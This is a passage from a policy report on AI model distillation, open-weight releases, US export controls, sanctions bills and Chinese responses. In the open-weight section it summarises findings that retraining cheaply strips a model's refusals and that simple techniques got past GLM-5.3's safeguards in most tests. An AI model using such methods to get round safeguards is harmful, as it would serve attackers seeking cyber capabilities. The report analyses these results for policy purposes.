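Allied governments would lose an alternative to Chinese models. A health ministry that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can't use a model that runs only on an American company's servers. It might also worry about being cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026. Mistral is one European option, but the ministry may well choose a Chinese model if it performs better. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away to sell the technology around them, which makes the user dependent.

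The ministry would also inherit the model's weaknesses. CNAS (2026) reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. With the weights, the ministry could correct such a fault, but only if someone found it first.

### A release cannot be recalled

Releasing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake because the developer can't withdraw published weights, but a company that waits can still publish its model next year.

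Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. The House committees cite an estimate that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3 and 6% cost $4,400. Airbnb relies on the same ability to retrain a model when it adapts Qwen to customer support, so a developer can't easily allow such adaptation without also letting users remove the safeguards.

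Many attackers would not even need to retrain it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Zhipu had said it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But someone running a downloaded copy can presumably leave out the screening and monitoring.

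GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could be due to chance. CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

There is less evidence of actual harm. Blanco reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. That is a short time, though, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The House committees cite public reports that the attackers who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

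Open release also gives rivals the same access as allies, as Chinese developers' early use of Meta's models showed. And developers rarely do enough testing before they release weights, which they can't undo. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, while most met none.

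These are strong reasons to withhold a model that is more dangerous than anything already available, but much weaker ones for a model like Ergo. Let B be the benefit that users lose during a delay, p the chance that testing in that time reveals a dangerous skill, H the harm that attackers could do with it, and a the share of that harm they could not do with existing models. Waiting is worthwhile when

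p × a × H > B.

Suppose delaying a model's release by three months costs users $60 million, and there is a 1% chance that the company finds a skill in that time that attackers could use to do $10 billion of damage. If no existing model has the skill, waiting avoids $100 million of expected harm, so the company should wait. If attackers could do 90% of the damage with existing models, waiting avoids only $10 million, so the company should publish the weights. These figures are invented, and in practice the share of the damage attackers could do anyway is very hard to estimate.

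### Delays, smaller models and vetted access

A company can delay the release of a model's weights instead of withholding them forever. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. If a company today waited about three months, roughly how far Chinese developers trail American ones, the weights would save Chinese developers little time. American users would still get an open-weight model close to China's best. But the company would lose some API customers to free copies of a three-month-old model, so it would have a commercial reason to wait much longer.

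A delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before comparable models were widely available, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A delay works well against cyberattacks because programmers can fix software. A few months would help much less against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because people can't quickly be made less vulnerable to disease.

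Companies could instead release only their smaller models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, though automated downloads inflate that share. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models can run on a personal device. Small models would suit many companies with simple, repetitive tasks, but Anysphere would probably still want to build its coding model on a large Chinese one. Safety researchers could not examine behaviour that appears only in larger models. A size limit would also need regular revision, because distillation keeps making small models more capable.

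Vetted access would help researchers most. A company could send them the weights under contract, but the weights might leak, as LLaMA's did. Keeping the weights on the company's own computers and letting researchers run their experiments there would be safer. Researchers could examine the model's internal activations without being able to copy the model. But they could not keep an archived version, and the company would decide who got to look for faults in its product. Airbnb and the health ministry would gain nothing, since neither could run the model on computers of its choosing.

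## What has the US government done, and what could it require?

American companies voluntarily imposed most of the restrictions described so far. The federal government has accused Chinese developers of copying American models, warned companies about it and drafted penalties. But as of early December 2026, it does not appear to have responded to distillation by sanctioning any Chinese developer or adding one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence.

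### Memos and warnings

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios. It went to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, so it creates no duties for companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes its four commitments: officials would tell US AI companies about foreign copying campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable.

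The memo named no Chinese company, Defense One (2026) reported. But the next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger action, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy that links distillation to chip access.

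In June President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on the military's use of AI. GovExec (2026) reports that it directs the defence secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied. The memorandum gives companies no orders about copying.

The threats became more specific in July. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers who built their models on "theft" could face sanctions, and that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. If officials published those watermarks and a way to test for them, that would be much better evidence than a count of accounts.

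The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six developers. It has no legal force, so an American cloud company can keep serving one of them without breaking any law. But the company would find it harder to claim later that it had no reason to be suspicious.

### Bills in Congress

The main bill on copying is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. As introduced, it would work like this:

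1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies decide which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which have supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes the names of recent attackers on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. Within 210 days, the interagency committee that controls the Entity List votes on whether to add attackers, account suppliers and their majority-owned affiliates.
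4. The president may freeze their assets in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with them.

Most of these duties fall on government agencies. American companies would share information voluntarily, and the bill would restrict their business only after officials had listed or sanctioned someone.

The deadlines create a loophole, perhaps by accident. The vote in step 3 covers only attacks that happen after the assessment in step 1 is complete. If officials took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover the attacks of the following

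210 − 180 = 30 days.

A developer that stopped copying in time could avoid that vote, but the president could still sanction it for earlier attacks.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, require the equivalent of five more full-time employees, and affect "very few additional people and entities". Anthropic traced about 25,000 accounts to a single campaign, so five employees would probably depend heavily on evidence from the companies.

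Supporters hoped to attach H.R. 8283 to the 2027 defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes in some form every year. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for this in June. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) named three chip bills expected in the Senate version, but not H.R. 8283. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). It is uncertain whether the final version will include penalties for distillation, and H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law by early December.

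In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

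Harrigan argues that China is choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy for "5 to 10% of the spend", so that it can overtake the United States once American investment falters. This is a theory about Chinese strategy, not a measurement. Chinese developers also have good reasons to spend more if they can get the chips.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China recommended penalising illicit extraction and sharing more threat information. Committees cannot penalise a Chinese developer themselves, so the Commerce or Treasury Department would have to act, or Congress would have to pass a law.

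### Is answering an API request an export?

US export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. If Moonshot's staff in Beijing send a prompt to a model running in Virginia, the weights and chips stay in Virginia and only the reply leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat providing cloud computing or API replies as supplying a controlled item, according to CNAS. If BIS put Moonshot on the Entity List, a US company would need a licence to send it a server but might not need one to answer its prompts.

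Export controls may still cover some of a model's replies. A reply containing restricted technical data, such as the design of a missile part, would presumably count as an export, just as an email with the same data would. A lawyer might also argue that a program written by the model is software, so sending it to a listed company needs a licence.

The government has also used export controls to restrict access to models. In June 2026, soon after CNAS published its analysis, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order suggests that officials think existing law gives them more authority than CNAS's account implies, though an order this narrow does not establish that every API reply is an export.

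The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which CNAS wants Congress to pass, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items, including through cloud services and APIs. A customer who sends a prompt uses the chips that run the model. Under the act, BIS could require a licence for that remote use if the chips are controlled, even if they are in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which users and uses need a licence.

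A president could act sooner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. CNAS recommends an executive order declaring adversarial distillation a national emergency and banning Americans from providing AI services to named foreign developers. IEEPA can cover services, so officials would not have to show that a model's reply is an item. But CNAS says that without the Remote Access Security Act, neither the Entity List nor an IEEPA order could fully stop American hosts from processing distillation requests.

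An order might also face a court challenge, because IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in information or informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The government could answer that the Treasury has usually read the exemption as not covering material made on request, a description that fits a model's reply fairly well.

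Chip controls do not close this gap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes November 2026 restrictions that threaten Moonshot's access to computing power. These restrictions limit which machines a developer can use but do not prevent it from querying American models.

### What officials could require

The government has five main tools, apart from further warnings.

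| Tool | Who would have to obey | How officials could find a breach | What the target could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying US-controlled items to the listed company | Shipping records, tips, suppliers' own disclosures | Buy through an unlisted company |
| Sanctions | US people and companies, including banks | Checks on payments and customers | Use suppliers and banks outside the US |
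| Mandatory identity checks | Model developers, cloud platforms, perhaps routers | Audits of providers' records | Rent an account that somebody else has verified |
| Licences for API access | Companies that provide the covered models | Comparison of usage logs with licences | Hide behind a reseller, or use a model the rule does not cover |
| Legal protection for sharing threat data | Nobody, since it permits sharing without requiring it | Complaints or investigations if companies share too much | Reword prompts and change accounts |

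**Entity List.** Officials have to prove little to list a company. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

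Two companies that Anthropic has linked to the use of Claude's outputs were already on the Entity List, but not because of distillation. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over its work for China's military. Anthropic still attributed a copying campaign to Zhipu in the summer of 2026, and Zhipu went on to release GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making hardware harder to get, but it did not stop the company from using Claude.

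CNAS would also list resellers and foreign model routers that carry copiers' traffic. To catch those that reopen under new names, it wants BIS to tell American companies to look closely at any new company that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one.

**Sanctions.** CNAS proposes imposing sanctions in two stages. First, the Treasury would freeze the assets of resellers involved in known campaigns, and a narrower order would bar Americans from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the developers kept copying, the Treasury would also freeze their assets and those of any companies in which they own at least a 50% stake.

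The threat of sanctions would deter developers with a lot of foreign business much more than those with little. Alibaba, for example, has far more business abroad than DeepSeek. As a hypothetical, suppose a large company would lose $1 billion of foreign business if the Treasury sanctioned it. A 5% chance of sanctions would then mean an expected loss of $50 million, many times the $1.6 million estimated earlier for all the outputs MiniMax collected. For a developer with only $20 million at stake, the expected loss would be $1 million, and copying might still be profitable.

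Sanctions on Alibaba would also hurt Americans. Just Security warns that under blocking sanctions, companies like Airbnb that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would be unsure whether they could keep using those models. The Treasury could issue a general licence, which permits a type of transaction for everyone, or give companies time to switch.

H.R. 8283 allows but does not require the president to impose sanctions, and Just Security defends that choice. Discretion lets the president withhold sanctions from an attacker in return for a promise to stop. That promise would be hard to verify, because American companies might not be able to tell a developer that had stopped copying from one that had found a better disguise. Threats also lose force if nobody carries them out, and officials have been threatening unspecified measures since April.

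**Identity checks.** Rules requiring companies to verify their customers would bind even those that don't want to turn customers away. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud providers in January 2024 but had not finalised it when the Biden administration left office a year later. The proposal mainly covered computer rental, so officials would need to extend it to companies that sell access to AI models.

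The hard part is deciding which customers to check. Officials could spare small businesses by exempting anyone who spends less than, say, $1,000 a month. But in the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators in June, the average account would have spent about $144 over 44 days on the earlier assumptions:

$144 × 30 ÷ 44 ≈ $98 a month.

Such an exemption would let through almost every account of that size. Checking everyone would cost more, and resellers would still sell verified accounts. A rule could instead require providers to look for accounts that behave alike and verify the whole group, which is slower but fits how copiers operate.

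The US government could require AI companies to get a licence before giving customers under Chinese control access to any model, or only to the most capable ones. This would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses those customers, but more at companies whose rules depend only on where a customer is located.

Civil penalties under US export law generally do not require proof that the exporter meant to break the rules. If BIS applied that standard to API access, a company could be fined for serving a reseller that had lied to it. Companies would then have reason to refuse any customer who looked suspicious, or to shut out everybody, as Anthropic did after the June order. If the rule punished only companies that ignored obvious warning signs, they would have less reason to turn away honest customers, but they could more easily avoid liability by not checking who their customers were.

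**Sharing threat data.** A copier can split requests for GPT-5.5 among OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon, so each host sees only part of the campaign, and that part may look like ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum's members have begun to share information. But competitors that exchange information about customers can appear to be dividing up a market, and Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that the members share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

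CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of text. If OpenAI and Google both submitted the same code, they would know they had received the same suspicious prompt without revealing its text to each other. Social media companies use a similar system against terrorist videos. A prompt is easier to disguise than a video, though, because someone trying to copy a model's capabilities can have a small model reword every question. An ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes, so the companies would need codes that stay similar when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning.

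Antitrust is the easier legal problem for sharing information about distillation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote protection for it into law the next year. CNAS and the Law Reform Institute, a legal think tank, want the agencies to say the same about sharing information on distillation. The Stored Communications Act is a harder problem because it restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether that exception covers sharing across a whole industry.

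This is the cheapest of the five tools, and it would make the others work better, since both a licence rule and a sanctions case depend on knowing who sent the requests. CNAS also wants the NSA to tell companies which Chinese organisations are behind disguised accounts, which no company can reliably work out from its own logs.

### Doubts about the definition, the proof and the reach

H.R. 8283 could cover far more than industrial-scale copying. As introduced, it counts unauthorised use of a closed model to develop another one as an attack if the user gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. The bill sets no minimum scale. An "entity of concern" can be an organisation from China or Russia, or any foreign person who carries out such an attack. Read literally, the definition could include a Canadian student who trained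 a small model on Gemini's answers against Google's terms.

The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a related complaint from critics of the bill, who object to basing federal penalties on terms of service, which vary and change often. They would penalize only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and would add explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

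Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, makes almost the same distinction, arguing that the United States should punish "industrial-scale fraud" but not ban the technique itself, because nobody could enforce a ban. Fedasiuk believes the government already has the legal powers it needs. CNAS's definition covers only copying at scale for a foreign adversary. Either limit would protect the Canadian student and most researchers, and Congress could add one without weakening the case against anyone Anthropic has accused.

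The second dispute is about proof. Officials usually cannot watch a Chinese developer train a model, so H.R. 8283 would let them infer the developer's purpose from the number and pattern of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, and the timing of its next release. That is reasonable, and close to how Anthropic identifies campaigns now. But the State Department could not publish a company's confidential information without that company's permission, so a developer might be put on the public list without ever seeing the evidence against it. The critics want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

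Unlike the critics, Just Security hopes the bill would give Congress government findings on each developer, including how much distillation contributed to its models, in place of disclosures by the companies that say they were copied. Whether it did so would depend on how much the agencies found out for themselves. Officials' claims also need checking. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had copied Fable for Kimi K3, which the dates make hard to believe. A mistaken sanction is harder to undo than a mistaken post on X, and it can cut a company off from its bank.

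Proving who copied also does not show how much the copying helped. CNAS accepts that outsiders cannot measure the gain, but argues that policymakers should act anyway because capable companies would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless. This is a fair argument for penalising fraud, which is wrong whether or not it works. It is a weaker argument for measures that impose large costs on American cloud companies and their customers, because the benefit must be big enough to justify those costs.

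Even a well-targeted penalty may not reach everyone who benefits from copying. Fedasiuk expects enforcement to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. According to research cited by Just Security, a few developers extract capabilities from American models, and others acquire them from the open-weight models those developers publish. H.R. 8283 covers only attacks on closed American models. A second Chinese developer that downloaded Kimi K3 and trained on its answers would benefit from any capabilities Moonshot had taken from Claude, but officials could not list it under the bill because it would not have attacked an American model.

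## Is one rule for all better than separate company policies?

A copier that loses access to one American model can often switch to a competitor's. The first company has then lost sales and inconvenienced its customers while barely delaying the copier. A single rule for all US providers would stop copiers from switching between them. But it would take longer to write and be harder to correct than a company's own policy, and it would give the government more power over who may use a model.

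### Moonshot's new teachers

Moonshot is the clearest case so far. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said Google's and Meta's latest releases made them attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

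Moonshot had probably switched before. In October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). By then Anthropic had been tightening access to Claude's reasoning for about two months, while OpenAI's testers could still extract Astra's hidden reasoning in more than half of their attempts.

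OpenAI described its stronger defences on 20 November. In early December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's latest Gemini models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which summarises that article, says Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures.

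These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the order of events may be less clear than it seems. The September advisory from the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI describes Chinese companies copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Moonshot may therefore have been copying Gemini all along and then shifted more of its copying to Google.

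The switch also seems to have slowed Moonshot down, since the same person said the safeguards had delayed its work. A copier that switches to a new teacher model needs new accounts, prompts and filters, and the new model may be weaker at the skills the copier wants most.

### How much one company can take away

Suppose company A's best model is three months ahead of company B's, and B's is five months ahead of the best open-weight model. (These figures are invented.) A copier shut out completely by A alone loses three months, because it can still copy B's model. If B shuts it out too, it is left with the open-weight model and loses eight months.

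| Who shuts copiers out | Best teacher left | Loss in teacher quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | None |
| B only | A | None |
| A only | B | 3 months |
| A and B | The open-weight model | 8 months |

As a general rule,

loss = lead of the best model − lead of the best model the copier can still use.

B's defences delay copiers by a further five months, but only once A has shut them out. If a third company had a model one month behind A's and did not shut copiers out, defences at both A and B would delay them by only one month. A rule that covered two of the three strongest companies would therefore achieve little.

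How much a copier loses when one company cuts off its access differs from skill to skill. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities of each American model. Company B might be behind overall but have the best model for reading scientific diagrams. A copier that lost access to B would then be worse at learning that skill, even if it could still use A.

The loss in teacher quality is a rough upper limit on the follower's delay, because a developer also advances through its own reinforcement learning, engineering and data, and it keeps the outputs it has already collected. If copying accounted for a quarter of a developer's progress, again for illustration, switching to a teacher eight months behind the old one might delay it by about two months, and switching to one three months behind by about three weeks. The delay could be shorter still because,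 as Lambert points out, the strongest model is often not the best teacher, though the work of switching could add to it.

### Why a company might keep selling

Suppose a copier's purchases would bring in $10 million of profit, which A and B would share equally if both sold to it. The copied model would later cost each company $8 million in profit. Assume either company's outputs would be good enough to make the copy, so the copier fails only if both block it. The table shows each company's profit or loss in millions of dollars.

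| | B keeps selling | B blocks the copier |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps selling** | A −3, B −3 | A +2, B −8 |
| **A blocks the copier** | A −8, B +2 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by selling to the copier, whatever B does. If B blocks the copier, A makes $2 million by selling and nothing by blocking. If B sells, A loses $3 million by selling and $8 million by blocking. B has the same incentives, so both sell and each loses $3 million. A law that required both to block the copier would make them better off, because both would break even.

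Whether a law is needed depends on how much harm the copy does. If the copy cost each company $12 million, A would lose $2 million by selling to the copier after B had blocked it, because the copier's whole business is worth $10 million. A would therefore rather block the copier too, and each company would only need to trust the other to do the same. In general, a company has reason to join its rival in blocking a copier when the copy would cost it more than the copier's whole business is worth.

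Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may well be in that position. The campaigns priced earlier were worth a few million dollars each, and a good copy could plausibly cost a leading developer much more. A model router, by contrast, earns a margin on every token and may have no frontier model of its own to protect, so a mandate would make more difference to routers than to the leading developers.

Anthropic tightened its defences before it could count on its rivals to do the same. A company that cared only about the profits in the table would not have done so, but Anthropic also had national security reasons. 许 reports that in October Anthropic published its methods, partly to show that effective defences are feasible, and urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build their own. OpenAI and then Google took further steps within about three months of Anthropic's first restrictions.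 That is some evidence that companies will follow a leader without a law, though Washington was also pressing them to act. During those months, copiers could still use other strong American models.

### What rivals can agree on

The leading companies already forbid the same conduct. Policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the Chinese developers' copying a breach of their terms. The companies could still do much more to enforce those terms together. In February, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers.

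Partner companies can share threat data fairly easily. OpenAI and Microsoft opened a joint investigation into DeepSeek soon after it released R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Competitors have to be more careful, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have reportedly shared little because of antitrust worries. But a network address, a payment card or an unusual pattern of prompts can help another company find the same copier without revealing anyone's prices or plans.

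Agreeing on whom to refuse is riskier. US antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer may be forming an illegal group boycott. If Anthropic warned Google about a group of accounts and Google banned them after its own review, both would be fairly safe. They would be at much greater legal risk if they promised each other to turn away every Chinese-owned customer, even though each could adopt that policy alone.

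A lawsuit filed in September gives companies another reason for caution. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers accused Anthropic and three rivals of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would not wait for one. The suit does not concern distillation, and the plaintiffs may well lose, but it shows that plaintiffs can cite a company's public call for joint restraint as evidence against it.

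An industry body could set common standards in the open. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for one. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its purpose is AI safety, and it might never deal with copying.

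The AI companies would model their body on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The AI companies' body would have no government supervisor, and unless the law made membership compulsory, a company that disliked a rule against copying could stay out. If Meta stayed out, for example, Moonshot could keep using Meta's models.

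### Comparing the options

| | Separate company policies | Voluntary coordination | Legal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | Usually months or years, though an emergency order can take effect at once |
| Coverage | One company's models | Companies that join | Every US provider the rule names |
| Accuracy | Detailed view of the company's own traffic | Can link accounts across companies | Can add intelligence, but relies on companies' records |
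| Accountability | Appeal to the company that made the decision | Weak unless members publish their decisions | Congress and the courts, with gaps under export law |
| Reversibility | The company can change its mind the same day | Members have to agree | Officials or Congress have to act again |

Companies can act much faster than the government. Anthropic expanded its preserved thinking check in stages, and the check also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. If officials wrote such a check into a regulation, they would have to revise the regulation whenever copiers found a way around it. The main bill against copying has been in Congress since April.

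Companies and lawmakers both have trouble telling copying from honest use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common copying method it lists also has honest uses. For example, both a copier and a teacher may ask a model to criticise a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer. A company can check the rest of an account's activity before it decides, and can loosen a filter that blocks too many people. Lawmakers have to define the offence in advance, so the scale of the copying and the use of false identities are important to the definition.

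Companies are less reliable at identifying the organisation behind an account, as Johnson's doubts about OpenAI's case against Moonshot suggest. Intelligence agencies can help, but officials' accusations also need evidence.

A law should provide more accountability than company policies. Anthropic judges appeals against its own bans, while a government licensing system could be required to give reasons and defend them in court. But this depends on which law officials use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. A customer wrongly refused a license under that law might have little more recourse than one Anthropic bans today.

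Sokhansanj warns of the risk of locking in restrictions that turn out to do little. An expiry date would reduce that risk. For example, Congress could set a mandate to expire after two years unless officials showed that it had lengthened follower lag.

### The case for company discretion

A government that licenses access to AI models can decide who may use them. It could turn that power against a foreign company during trade talks, or against people whose research it disliked. Customers it refused would have no lawful American alternative, whereas a customer refused by Anthropic can usually try OpenAI or Google. This lack of alternatives is also what makes a mandate effective against copiers.

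Separate policies also let companies try different defences. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect countermeasures in the outputs they collect. If a regulation made every provider use the same defence, a copier that beat it once could copy all their models. A better mandate would set goals for providers, such as investigating groups of linked accounts, and let them choose the methods.

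Letting companies set their own policies works less well when a company has little to lose from copying or cannot see who its customers are. Many routers and resellers are in this position, so the case for binding them by law is stronger than the case for telling Anthropic how to design its filters.

### Would the leaders write the rule for themselves?

Leading companies might welcome a mandate that hurt smaller rivals more than it hurt them. When OpenAI revealed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, the companies' interest in antitrust relief made many people suspect ulterior motives, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that the largest developers can absorb the costs of safety rules that smaller competitors cannot.

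The same could happen with rules against copying. If, for illustration, identity checks and audits cost every provider $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01% of its October run rate.

A legal ban on training with competitors' outputs could do more damage than compulsory customer checks. This kind of training, known as distillation, is standard practice in the industry, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Ai2, an American research institute, distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models, and much of Nvidia's latest Nemotron line comes from Chinese open-weight models. xAI also distilled OpenAI's models. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the article, worked on Olmo and so has a stake in keeping the practice legal. Still, if Congress made every breach of a company's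 terms of service an offence, OpenAI could use a law written against Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to threaten American competitors.

A mandate would not benefit the largest companies equally. Under a federal ownership rule, OpenAI might lose the kind of customers that Anthropic has already given up. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic has lobbied on the issue and, during President Trump's visit to China in May, published a policy paper on US-China competition that highlighted distillation. This does not prove that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, since a company that has given up sales would want its competitors to do the same even if it meant them no harm.

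Congress could limit the burden by exempting any model that is no better than the best open-weight model. By the earlier formula, a copier gains nothing from such a model that it could not get from a free download. The exemption would spare most start-ups with little reduction in follower lag. It would need exceptions for specialised models that lead in one important skill, and it should not cover small companies that resell access to frontier models.

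### Suppliers outside the United States

A US rule on API access would not stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, or France's Mistral from selling its own models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which suggests that these models' outputs are also good enough to be useful for training other models.

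Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed model by only about three months on Raschka's measure, so even if nobody evaded a US rule, copiers would at first have a teacher model no further behind than that. A smaller Chinese developer could still train on Kimi's outputs, but Moonshot, which develops Kimi, would have no better teacher than its own model.

The loss could grow if Kimi's progress depends heavily on American outputs, because the best open-weight model would also improve more slowly. It could shrink if a company outside the United States sold access to a stronger model. The US government could ask allies to adopt the same rule, but allied governments would face much the same choice as companies A and B, because their companies could win the customers that American ones had to refuse.

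## How has China responded, and could the restrictions backfire?

Chinese officials have responded to American complaints about copying with denials, warnings and offers to talk, while guarding China's own AI technology more closely. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have retaliated against any US measure aimed at distillation, though the US has taken little action against it.

### From Chengdu to a threat of countermeasures

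US officials complained about copying at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, but the talks ended without any concrete Chinese commitment, AsiaOne reported. On 27 July, after senior US officials talked of investigations and sanctions, China's commerce ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" in response, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argued that Chinese and American frontier models come out too close together for copying to explain Chinese progress. That is a fair objection to the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 on Claude Fable, but it is weak in general, because MiniMax redirected its copying to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release.

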